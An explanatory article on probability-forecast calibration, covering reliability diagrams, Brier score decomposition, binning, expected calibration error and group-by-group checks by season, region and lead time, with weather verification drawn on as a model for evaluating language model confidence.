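# Checking calibration group by group: weather forecast verification as a model for language model calibration claims

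## What it means for a probability forecast to be calibrated

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what happened afterwards. For probability forecasts, this includes checking calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the occasions when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same check to answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a calibrated model attaches 90% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 900 should be right. Weather services have decades of practice with this check, and they run it separately by season, place and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) as well as over all forecasts together.

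### One forecast, one outcome

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain for Tuesday and it rains, the forecast was not wrong, because a 30% forecast means that rain is expected on three such days in ten. A dry Tuesday would not have proved the forecast right either, since it would also have been consistent with a forecast of 5% or 45%. The only exceptions are forecasts of 0% and 100%. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, point out that a single contrary event is enough to spoil the calibration of these forecasts, and they take this as a good reason never to issue either.

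One day's weather is only weak evidence about whether a stated probability is right, and its effect can be calculated. In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein modeled how a user's trust in a stated probability would change with outcomes, and Wilks gives his formula in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. A stated probability ρ starts with the weight of L imaginary past forecasts, after which rain fell exactly as often as forecast. After n real forecasts of ρ, with rain on r of those days, the best estimate of the true chance is (Lρ + r)/(L + n). Epstein put his own L at about 10. With that value, one wet day after a 30% forecast raises the estimate from 30% to 36%, and one dry day lowers it to 27%. The standard deviation around the estimate stays at 13 or 14 percentage points either way. After a hundred forecasts of 30%, with rain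 on thirty of those days, it falls to about 4 points.

Checking calibration requires a collection of cases. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives this as the general rule for probability forecasts. Toth and colleagues define calibration and related properties as properties of a forecasting system, not of an individual forecast.

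Each case in the collection is a forecast-observation pair, made up of a stated probability, f, and an outcome, x, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast of rain followed by a wet day is the pair (0.3, 1). This coding requires an exact definition of the event. For the US probability of precipitation (PoP), the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)* defines the event as at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow at a specific point over a specific period. If rain falls in the next suburb but not at the gauge, x is 0.

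### The definition, with numbers

A set of forecasts is calibrated if p(x=1|f) = f for every probability f that the forecaster uses. The left-hand side is the relative frequency of the event among the cases with forecast f. Here is an invented forecaster who covers 100 days and uses only three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Days | Wet days | Dry days | Share wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
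| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| All days | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The first and last columns agree in each of the three forecast rows, so the forecaster is calibrated. A plot of the last column against the first is called a reliability diagram. In real data, the observed frequencies scatter around the forecast probabilities by chance. The bottom row gives the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all forecasts, here 30%. Meteorologists call this the climatological frequency.

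### Brier score and skill score

Besides checking calibration, forecasters want a single number for how far their probabilities lie from the outcomes. The usual one is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the mean of (f − x)² over all pairs, and lower is better. Diemer (1966), in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs*, reprinted the worked examples that staff at Weather Bureau stations in the western United States used to learn the arithmetic. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one, and a 2% forecast scores 0.0004 on a dry day and 0.9604 on a wet one. The mean for the 100 days in the table is 0.14.

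Brier's original score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts that scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale.

He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed. The squared error has this property. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and announces f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term does not depend on f, and the second is zero only when f = p, so announcing p gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by announcing 30% and 0.30 by announcing 0%.

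A raw Brier score is hard to compare across places, because rare events make it look good. In a desert town with rain on 2% of days, a forecaster who announces 2% every day scores 0.0196 with no knowledge of the weather at all. The skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement over a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of the reference)

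A forecaster who always announces the base rate b gets a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.21 for a base rate of 30%. The forecaster in the table therefore has a skill score of 1 − 0.14/0.21, or one third. A skill score of zero means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means that the reference was better. It also rained on three of Brier's ten occasions. His forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30% (both on the old scale), which gives a skill score of about 0.55, though ten cases are far too few to draw much from. In the Weather Bureau's trials of 1965–66, Diemer found that local stations improved on the base rate by an average of 21% for forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, and by 6% for forecasts between 36 and 72 hours ahead.

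Those trials came just before the United States began issuing routine rain probabilities to the public, though sources disagree on the date. According to Wilks, the first recognizably modern description of such forecasts may be Hallenbeck's of 1920, experiments in selected places followed in the mid-1950s, and the forecasts became an official nationwide product in 1965. The American Meteorological Society gives 1966. The Weather Bureau's own papers explain the difference, since they show that the Bureau planned the forecasts in 1965 but began issuing them to the public in 1966. George Cressman sent the regional directors a plan for precipitation probabilities in June 1965, and Ruth and Huntemann (2017) date the introduction of probability of precipitation (PoP) within the Bureau to that month. But the trial forecasts from October 1965 to March 1966 carried the instruction "not for public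 release", and *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973) puts the start of the system in the spring of 1966.

### Calibrated and uninformative

Now suppose a second forecaster looks up the town's base rate and forecasts a 30% chance of rain on each of the same 100 days. It rained on 30 of them, so p(x=1|f) = f holds for the only probability this forecaster stated. The second forecaster is as well calibrated as the first, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score is 0.21 and their skill score is zero.

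A forecaster who always gives the same probability needs a little luck to be calibrated, because nobody knows the coming season's frequency in advance and the forecast has to be based on past records. Brier calculated that a constant forecast of 20% over his ten occasions, three of them wet, would have scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.42 for a constant 30%. The 20% forecast would also have been miscalibrated, since 30% of the occasions were wet.

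The second forecaster lacks sharpness, the tendency of forecasts to move towards 0 and 1. Sharpness alone does not make forecasts good, since anyone can announce only 0% and 100% and be wrong half the time. Bickel and Kim note that base-rate forecasts are calibrated but not sharp, and that perfectly sharp forecasts are generally not calibrated.

### Reading the same table in two directions

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) separates these properties. It starts from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, p(f, x), which is the share of all cases that falls in each combination of forecast and outcome. Dividing the wet and dry counts in the table by 100 gives a joint distribution with six cells. For example, the 80% forecasts that preceded rain make up 0.16 of all cases. The six cells contain all the information in the pairs of forecasts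 and observations except the order of the cases.

Murphy and Winkler then split the joint distribution into a product, which can be done in two ways. The calibration-refinement factorization starts from the forecast:

p(f, x) = p(x|f) p(f)

Here p(f) is how often the forecaster uses each probability, which determines sharpness. Calibration depends on p(x|f), which is how often each outcome occurs when the forecaster gives probability f. For the cell just mentioned, the forecaster said 80% on 0.20 of the days and it rained on 0.80 of those days, so the cell's value is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.

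The likelihood-base rate factorization starts from the outcome:

p(f, x) = p(f|x) p(x)

It rained on 30 of the 100 days, and the first forecaster had said 80% before 16 of those 30. Multiplying 0.30 by 16/30 again gives 0.16, the share of days with both an 80% forecast and rain. Starting from the weather and looking back at the forecasts shows discrimination, which is how much the forecasts before wet days differed from those before dry days. The first forecaster had said 80% before 53% of the wet days and only 6% of the dry ones. The second had said 30% every day, so nobody could have used those forecasts to tell wet days from dry ones.

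The two directions can give quite different impressions of the same forecasts. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) gives an example using experimental forecasts of in-flight icing near large US cities. The outlooks, issued 12 to 18 hours ahead, averaged 0.52, and icing occurred 52% of the time. The short-term forecasts, for 1 to 8 hours ahead, averaged 0.46, but icing occurred only 35% of the time, so they were clearly too high. (Matching averages is a weaker condition than calibration, which has to hold at each stated probability, but a mismatch this large is a bad sign.) Grouped by outcome, however, the short-term forecasts were better at telling icing from no icing. They averaged 0.66 when icing followed and 0.37 when it did not, a gap of 0.29, while the gap for the outlooks was only 0.14.

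Brown also calculates that it takes 25 numbers to specify the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, because 13 permitted probabilities and two outcomes give 26 cells that must add up to one. Any single score leaves out most of that information.

### Calibration within groups

Every definition so far pools all the cases, so forecasts can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within a group. Suppose the first forecaster continues for some years and gives a 30% chance of rain on 300 days. If 90 of those days are wet, the forecasts are calibrated overall. But if half of the days fall in winter, with rain on 60 of 150, and half in summer, with rain on 30 of 150, the 30% forecast is too low for winter, when the rate is 40%, and too high for summer, when it is 20%.

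The conditional form of the definition catches this. Let z name the group that a case belongs to, such as the season, the region or the lead time. Forecasts are conditionally calibrated if

p(x=1|f, z) = f

for every f and every group z. This is a stronger demand than p(x=1|f) = f. If the observed frequency is f inside each group, then the pooled frequency is an average of numbers that all equal f, and it stays at f whatever the mix of groups. The reverse does not follow, as the winter and summer days show. The price is more numbers to estimate: Brown's 25 become 100 with four seasons.

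Meteorologists have long checked calibration group by group. Bickel and Kim condition on the lead time l, so the joint distribution is p(f, x|l) and calibration is p(1|f, l) = f. They calculate the mean forecast, base rate, Brier score and skill score separately for each lead time from zero to nine days. Their reason is that weather gets harder to predict further ahead but calibration need not get worse, because an event forecast at 30% should happen 30% of the time whether the forecast is for the next hour or next year. A forecaster who knows less about next week than about tomorrow should give probabilities closer to the base rate, as Diemer's stations were instructed to do, and so lose sharpness rather than calibration. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler applied their framework to National Weather Service rain probabilities and found them relatively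 well calibrated in general, with some differences in quality by season, by lead time and between model-based and human forecasts.

Forecasts can be calibrated within each group, as they can be overall, simply by matching base rates. If it rains on 40% of winter days and 20% of summer days, someone who forecasts those percentages every day of each season is calibrated in both seasons, even though the forecasts use only the date and the seasonal averages.

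### What the forecast and the event are for a language model

A language model's answer does not normally come with a probability, and there are two common ways to get one. The first uses token probabilities. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. Free-text answers are harder, because multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence gives a number that also drops when there are many ways to word the same answer. One workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true, and read off the probability of the word "true".

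The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as part of its reply. The model may write "80%" or "fairly sure", and the researcher has to convert verbal phrases like "fairly sure" into numbers before checking them. The two methods can give different figures for the same answer, so good calibration under one doesn't guarantee good calibration under the other.

In either case, the event is that a grader marks the answer correct. So f is the confidence, x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the grader corresponds to the rain gauge. The definitions above then apply, with z as, say, the subject of the question. But the base rate is now the model's own accuracy, which depends on both the model and the choice of questions, whereas how often it rains in a town does not depend on the forecaster. A model that gets 60% of a test right and attaches 60% confidence to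 every answer is calibrated on that test. On a harder test, where it gets 40% right, the same 60% confidence is 20 points too high.

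## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

Before plotting anything, the person checking a set of forecasts has to define the event and choose the observation that will show whether it happened. Bickel and Kim checked the rain probabilities on the website of The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster. Each probability covered 7 am to 7 pm, but the website archived only daily rainfall, so a shower at 3 am would have counted as rain in the forecast period. They used hourly station records instead, with the usual threshold of 0.01 inch. They also had to move the window by an hour in summer, because the station archive stays on standard time all year.

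The next step is to match each forecast with an observation. The Weather Channel's forecasts were for zip codes, and most of the weather stations were at airports, so Bickel and Kim paired each zip code with the nearest station. They dropped eight of their fifty locations because the nearest station was more than 20 km away. For the other 42, the average distance was about 7 km. For same-day forecasts, they also removed any rain that fell before the forecast time, because a forecaster shouldn't get credit for predicting rain that has already fallen.

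What remains is sorting and counting. Take another invented forecaster, who divides the 100 days of the earlier table into the same three piles but announces 20%, 50% and 90% where the first forecaster announced 10%, 30% and 80%:

| Stated probability | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 50% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All days | 100 | 30 | 30% |

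The reliability diagram has stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so this forecaster gets three points, at (20, 10), (50, 30) and (90, 80). A diagonal line from corner to corner marks perfect calibration, and all three points lie below it.

The last step is to add the counts, usually as a small bar chart of how often the forecaster used each probability. Without them, a point based on five cases looks the same as one based on five thousand. METviewer's *Reliability Plots*, the guide to a plotting tool for forecast verification, warns that some samples may be too small for conclusions. The bars also show sharpness. According to the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a peak near the base rate is a sign that the forecasts have little sharpness.

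### Common shapes

Points below the diagonal indicate over-forecasting, meaning the stated probabilities are too high, and points above it indicate under-forecasting. In METviewer's example of 24-hour rainfall over the eastern United States, the event occurred only about 35% of the time when the forecast probability was 55%.

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Events given a 90% chance might happen 75% of the time, and events given a 10% chance might happen 20% of the time. The points then lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, so a line through them is flatter than the diagonal. The Met Office's illustration, for seasonal temperatures in the warmest fifth of the range, has this flatter slope, and events given a 65% chance in it happen about 55% of the time. Papers on language models often call any confidence above accuracy "overconfident",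 including what a meteorologist would call over-forecasting.

A slope steeper than the diagonal indicates underconfidence, which also occurs in real forecasts. A known puzzle in long-range forecasting is that some models predict the real climate better than they predict their own simulations. Strommen, MacRae and Christensen (2023) show in *On the relationship between reliability diagrams and the "signal-to-noise paradox"* that, under simplifying statistical assumptions, this puzzle is equivalent to a slope above 1.

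### The "no resolution" and "no skill" lines

In 1986 Hsu and Murphy described an extended version of the plot, the attributes diagram. One of its extra lines is a horizontal line at the base rate, labeled "no resolution". If all of a forecaster's points lie on this line, the event happens equally often whatever probability the forecaster gives, so the forecasts don't separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

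The other line, "no skill", runs halfway between the horizontal line and the diagonal. Its position follows from the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, with a pile's observed frequency o in place of p. Announcing f for that pile scores o(1 − o) + (f − o)², and announcing the base rate b scores o(1 − o) + (b − o)². So the forecaster beats the base rate in that pile only if o is closer to f than to b, and the two scores are equal when o is halfway between f and b.

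Points add to the skill score if they lie above the "no skill" line to the right of the base rate, or below the line to the left of it. Many diagrams shade this area. In the table, the base rate is 30%, so the line is at 60% for a forecast of 90%, and the observed 80% is above it. For a forecast of 20%, the line is at 25%, and the observed 10% is below it, so both points add to the score. For a forecast of 50%, the line is at 40%, but it rained on only 30% of those days, so the forecaster would have done better on them by forecasting the base rate.

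A point can be far from the diagonal and still show skill. The base rate in METviewer's example is about 5%, which puts the "no skill" line at 30% for a forecast of 55%, and the observed 35% is above that. A point closer to the diagonal can also show no skill. Bickel and Kim found that when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time, against a base rate of 18%. These forecasts picked out unusually dry days, but they scored worse than forecasting the base rate would have, because 20% is further from 5.5% than 18% is.

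### Splitting the Brier score

Averaging that formula over all the piles gives a way to split the Brier score into three parts. Write f for the stated probability in a pile and o for its observed frequency, and weight each pile by its share of the cases. Then

Brier score of the forecasts = average of (f − o)² + average of o(1 − o)

A constant forecast of the base rate, which has a Brier score of b(1 − b), obeys the same formula:

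b(1 − b) = average of (o − b)² + average of o(1 − o)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the term they share:

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures how far the points are from the diagonal. Despite its name, it is a penalty, so a calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution measures how far the points are from the horizontal line, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is largest when the event happens half the time.

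For the forecaster in the table:

- reliability = 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.019
- resolution = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.070
- uncertainty = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210

The Brier score is therefore 0.019 − 0.070 + 0.210 = 0.159, and scoring the 100 days one by one gives the same figure. *RelDiag* (Kröner, Rust and colleagues, 2015) gives the skill score as resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, which here is 0.051/0.21, or 24%. The first forecaster had the same piles but calibrated labels, and scored 0.14 with a skill of 33%. The 0.019 difference between the two Brier scores is the reliability term.

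Murphy published this split in 1973 with a long derivation. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that reliability and resolution are differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts: the forecasts as issued, recalibrated forecasts that replace each stated probability with the frequency observed after it, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is how much recalibration would improve the score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts would score than the base rate.

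Anyone with enough past cases can improve reliability by relabeling 20% forecasts as 10% and 50% forecasts as 30%, but relabeling a group of forecasts doesn't separate its wet days from its dry ones. Zhu and Ebert, of the US and Australian forecasting centers, likewise say that statistical correction can always improve reliability, at least in principle, but cannot improve resolution.

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) compares several methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, on 92 days in the 2016 rainy season, using a version of the split described below. The 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a leading global system, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for the base rate. Miscalibration added 0.066 to the ensemble's score, and resolution subtracted only 0.044.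 Statistical correction reduced the miscalibration to 0.018, but it also reduced the resolution to 0.030. A purely statistical forecast had the best score, 0.206, with nearly the same miscalibration as the corrected ensemble, 0.017, and much better resolution, 0.056.

### How far a point can stray by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will scatter around the diagonal. If the true chance is f on each of N independent occasions, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)/N). Bickel and Kim use this to draw a band around the diagonal that should contain 99% of calibrated points:

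f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

The Weather Channel gave its same-day 20% forecast 4,930 times. For a calibrated forecaster, the observed frequency would have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/4,930), or about 0.0057. Multiplying by 2.576 gives about 0.015, so the observed frequency would almost always fall between 18.5% and 21.5%. The actual frequency was 5.5%, about 25 standard deviations below 20%.

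In the table with 100 days, the band runs from about 5% to 35% for the forecast of 20%, from 26% to 74% for 50%, and from 73% to 107% for 90%. All three points fall inside their bands, even though every forecast probability is at least ten points too high. With ten times as many days and the same frequencies, all three would fall outside. The impossible upper limit of 107% arises because the formula relies on a normal approximation. Bickel and Kim consider this approximation very good when N × f(1 − f) is above 10, and none of the groups here is big enough to meet that condition.

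Looking at the points one at a time can also hide over-forecasting, because three points that each look acceptable can together be good evidence of it when they all err in the same direction. This forecaster's probabilities add up to 43 expected wet days, but there were 30. For a calibrated forecaster, the number of wet days would have a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the shortfall is more than three standard deviations.

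These calculations treat the cases as independent, but Dimitriadis and colleagues caution that they may not be. Wet days tend to come in runs. The Met Office's illustration includes every grid point in North America over 16 years, and neighboring grid points are often warm together. When cases are correlated like this, the scatter is wider than the formula implies, so the band is too narrow.

### The choice of bins

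The invented forecaster used only three probabilities, so the piles were obvious. A computer model can produce 31.7% one day and 32.4% the next. Bröcker (2008) points out in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* that if no two forecasts are the same, the analyst cannot calculate observed frequencies for a single forecast value and has to group similar forecasts into bins. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, for example, uses ten bins, each ten percentage points wide.

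A reliability diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. For the corrected Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different plots. With only 92 forecasts, shifting a boundary can move a large part of a bin's cases into the next bin. Bins with equal numbers of cases don't solve the problem, because many forecasts may share a value that falls on a boundary. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* adds that an arbitrary choice of bins lets an analyst fudge the results, on purpose or by accident.

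Binning also affects the decomposition of the Brier score. The three terms combine to give the exact score only if all the forecasts in each bin are the same. In Siegert's example, 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one, the mismatch was under 0.0001. The recalibration method mattered far more. The reliability term was 0.022 with five bins of four to eight forecasts and 0.010 with a smooth fitted curve, so the same forecasts looked about twice as well calibrated with the curve.

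Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, kept the bins and showed how much scatter to expect. *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, a function in the statistical language R, implements their method. It draws a random sample from the real forecasts, with repeats allowed. For each sampled forecast it simulates an outcome, using the stated probability as the chance that the event occurs, so the artificial forecasts are calibrated by construction. It sorts these into the same bins, computes the frequencies, and repeats the process 500 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results for a bin becomes its consistency bar, and a real point outside that bar is hard to explain by chance.

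Consistency bars work with any set of bins and, unlike the simple band, allow for the spread of forecasts within each bin, but the analyst still has to choose the bins.

Dimitriadis and colleagues remove that choice with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The algorithm takes the observed frequency at each distinct forecast value, in ascending order of forecast. Whenever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. Suppose a forecaster issues equal numbers of 20%, 30% and 40% forecasts, and it rains after 10%, 40% and 30% of them, respectively. The last two frequencies are out of order, so both become 35%. The algorithm repeats this until no frequency is lower than the one before it, and forecast values that end up with the same frequency form a bin.

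For the European ensemble at Niamey, this gave one bin for forecasts from about 17% to 38%, after which it rained 12.5% of the time, and another for forecasts from about 40% to 81%, after which it rained 48% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, the method estimated the true frequencies more accurately than binning did, except when those frequencies hardly changed with the forecast. Its weakness is that it assumes an event never becomes rarer as the forecast rises, so it will flatten any real dip. Dimitriadis and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since practitioners routinely dismiss such dips as artifacts anyway.

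### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report a single number, expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure, crediting earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. It starts from the same bins as the reliability diagram, with the model's mean confidence in a bin as the stated probability and its accuracy as the observed frequency:

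ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

For the forecaster in the table, with one bin for each stated probability, this is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.13. On average, the stated probability is 13 percentage points away from the observed frequency. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. A forecaster who announced 0%, 10% and 70% for the same three piles would also have an ECE of 0.13, with every probability too low instead of too high. The reliability term loses the direction too, because it squares the gaps. Someone who wants to correct the forecasts needs the diagram, which shows the direction of each error.

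ECE also doesn't measure resolution. The earlier forecaster who said 30% every day has a better ECE, zero against 0.13, but a worse Brier score, 0.21 against 0.159. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same conflict in real data, on 842 test questions of which models answered about 28% correctly. The models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than a measure of behavioral consensus, whose ECE was about 0.07. But the stated confidence stayed near the base rate, while the consensus measure had twice the resolution and the lowest Brier score, so ranking the two by ECE would have put the more useful signal lower.

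High accuracy can hide the same weakness, because a model that is usually right will have a low ECE if it claims high confidence every time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this problem but still reports ECE because it is easy to interpret and standard in earlier work.

The Brier score isn't a safe substitute on its own. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration in several languages, reports that LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, about 42%, but nearly its best Brier score outside English. The model got most of the Chinese questions wrong, and a raw Brier score looks good when correct answers are rare, just as it does for rain forecasts in a desert town. The study advises against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is no better than chance.

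ECE is computed from bins, so it shares their problems. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed it for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and found that going from 10 bins to 20 changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The model gave most of its answers one of a few confidence values, such as 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many answers at once. The effect was smaller in *Beyond the Final Layer*, where LLaMA-3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for anything from 10 to 25 bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rose from each bin to the next. Like isotonic regression, this rule assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises.

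Chance also pushes ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will typically be about 3 points above or below 80%. ECE adds up the absolute values of these misses, so they can't cancel, and the model's ECE will be above zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that binned estimates of a squared version of ECE are also biased, and that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. An ECE of 0.03 may therefore reflect real miscalibration or only noise, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the number of answers in each bin.

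## Choosing the groups to check separately

Forecasts can be divided in any number of ways, but meteorologists mostly use a few groupings, each of which tends to catch a different kind of error. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler's 1992 study of US rain probabilities, grouped the forecasts by season, lead time and source (model or human). Taken together, the forecasts were well calibrated but somewhat weak in resolution and discrimination.

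The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, included similar divisions in a standard for forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead. The 2007 text of WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires reliability diagrams for temperature and rainfall in three bands of latitude, for four seasons and preferably at least two lead times. It tells forecasting centers to check each season and each lead time separately. According to the Met Office's *Technical User Guide*, the UK's long-range forecasts are checked by this standard's procedures.

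### Place

A computer model may forecast one region's weather well and another's badly, so the Met Office prepares a reliability diagram for each forecast region and, within each region, for each category of temperature or rainfall. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives examples from seasonal rain forecasts started in July for four to six months ahead. These forecasts were overconfident in the tropics and not reliable at all in Europe, where the guide advises against using them except in unusual circumstances. A separate ECMWF notebook sorts regions into five classes, from "perfect" to "dangerously useless", according to the slope of the line on the reliability diagram and the uncertainty in that slope.

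*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) checks one set of forecasts after dividing it into groups in several ways. The Climate Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, issues outlooks that give the chances that a coming month or three-month season will be cool, near normal or warm, and the chances that it will be dry, near normal or wet. The category boundaries are set so that a third of the years from 1961–90 fall in each category, which makes the base rate one third. Wilks checked the outlooks issued from December 1994 to December 1998 for 102 areas of the United States. The table below covers the stated chance of a warm season, issued half a month before the season began. The observed frequencies are calculated from his average forecasts and average errors.

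| Group | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 35% | 49% |
| Northwest | 36% | 60% |
| North-central | 33% | 31% |
| Northeast | 35% | 45% |
| Winter | 36% | 65% |
| Spring | 35% | 34% |
| Summer | 34% | 46% |
| Fall | 33% | 48% |

The average forecast was about right in the north-central states, 24 points too low in the Northwest, and 21 points too low in the South. The overall shortfall of 14 points overstates the error in the north-central states and understates it in the Northwest and the South.

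The rainfall outlooks differed even more by region. For the chance of a wet season up to two and a half months ahead, the slope on the reliability diagram was 1.39 in the South and −1.84 in the Northeast. A negative slope means that wet seasons were less frequent when the stated probability was higher. Wilks concluded that the outlooks for the north-central and northeastern regions were probably not useful for any purpose.

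These contrasts rest on less evidence than 102 areas and four years might suggest. A typical outlook map has three or fewer major features, so large blocks of neighboring areas turn out right or wrong together. But Wilks formed his regions by grouping areas with similar forecasts, without looking at the observations. Drawing them around the places where the forecasts failed would have guaranteed a contrast.

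### Season

The lower half of the table divides the same forecasts by time of year. The stated chance of a warm season was almost exactly right in spring and 29 points too low in winter. A seasonal check can also show that forecasters make their boldest forecasts at the wrong time of year. For rainfall up to two and a half months ahead, the Climate Prediction Center's forecasters typically moved about 8 points from their average forecast in winter, the most of any season, and about 1 point in summer, the least. But their small summer adjustments were in the right direction, and Wilks judged that they could have used bolder probabilities much more often. The fall outlooks for rain were poor at every lead time.

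The months to group together depend on the place. December to February is winter in Europe and summer in Australia, so a worldwide diagram for those months mixes the two seasons. WMO's latitude bands separate the hemispheres, and WMO notes in its standard that tropical areas may define their seasons differently. For results at individual grid points, WMO prefers twelve overlapping three-month seasons to the usual four.

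The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) goes further and keeps each season of each year separate. Its *Reliability diagrams for each season*, which covers one-month forecasts, has menus for 101 seasons from spring 2001 to spring 2026, three events, four forecast periods and three quantities (sea-level pressure, the height of the air at one upper level and its temperature at another). That makes 3,636 possible combinations. Each diagram comes with the skill score and its reliability and resolution parts. With so many diagrams, some will look bad by chance, and a single season has few independent cases.

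### Lead time

Checking each lead time separately shows whether forecasters move their probabilities far enough towards the base rate as they look further ahead. In Wilks's data, the stated chances of a wet season typically differed from their average by about 5 points at leads of up to two and a half months, and by only about 1 point at leads of seven and a half months or more. But the slope of the reliability line fell from 0.78 to −0.78, so at the longest leads the forecasters would have done better to keep to their average. For warm seasons, the slope was well above 1 at every lead, so the forecasters could have moved their probabilities further from the average.

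ECMWF's guide compares forecasts of the probability that a week or fortnight in Europe will be cold, with temperatures in the lowest third of the usual range. For days 5 to 11, most probabilities were below 20% or above 90%. For days 19 to 32, most were between 20% and 50%, not far from the base rate, and the forecasts were fairly well calibrated in that range. Forecasts should become less sharp as lead time increases, and these did.

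Lead-time groups have no obvious boundaries. Wilks computed a skill score for each of the thirteen seasonal leads and grouped the leads by the three clusters he saw in the scores, though he called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". Boundaries drawn after seeing the scores tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. Setting the boundaries in advance, as JMA does with its forecast weeks, avoids this.

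### Event definition

"Rain" can mean at least 0.01 inch or enough to flood a street, and forecasts that are well calibrated for one may not be for the other. The ECMWF guide plots six-day forecasts for four amounts of rain in 24 hours. When the stated chance was 20%, each amount fell about 20% of the time. But when the stated chance of more than 1 mm was 90%, that much rain fell only 60% of the time. The corresponding figure for more than 20 mm was 80%, but the guide reports very little confidence in that figure because the model so rarely gave heavy rain such a high probability.

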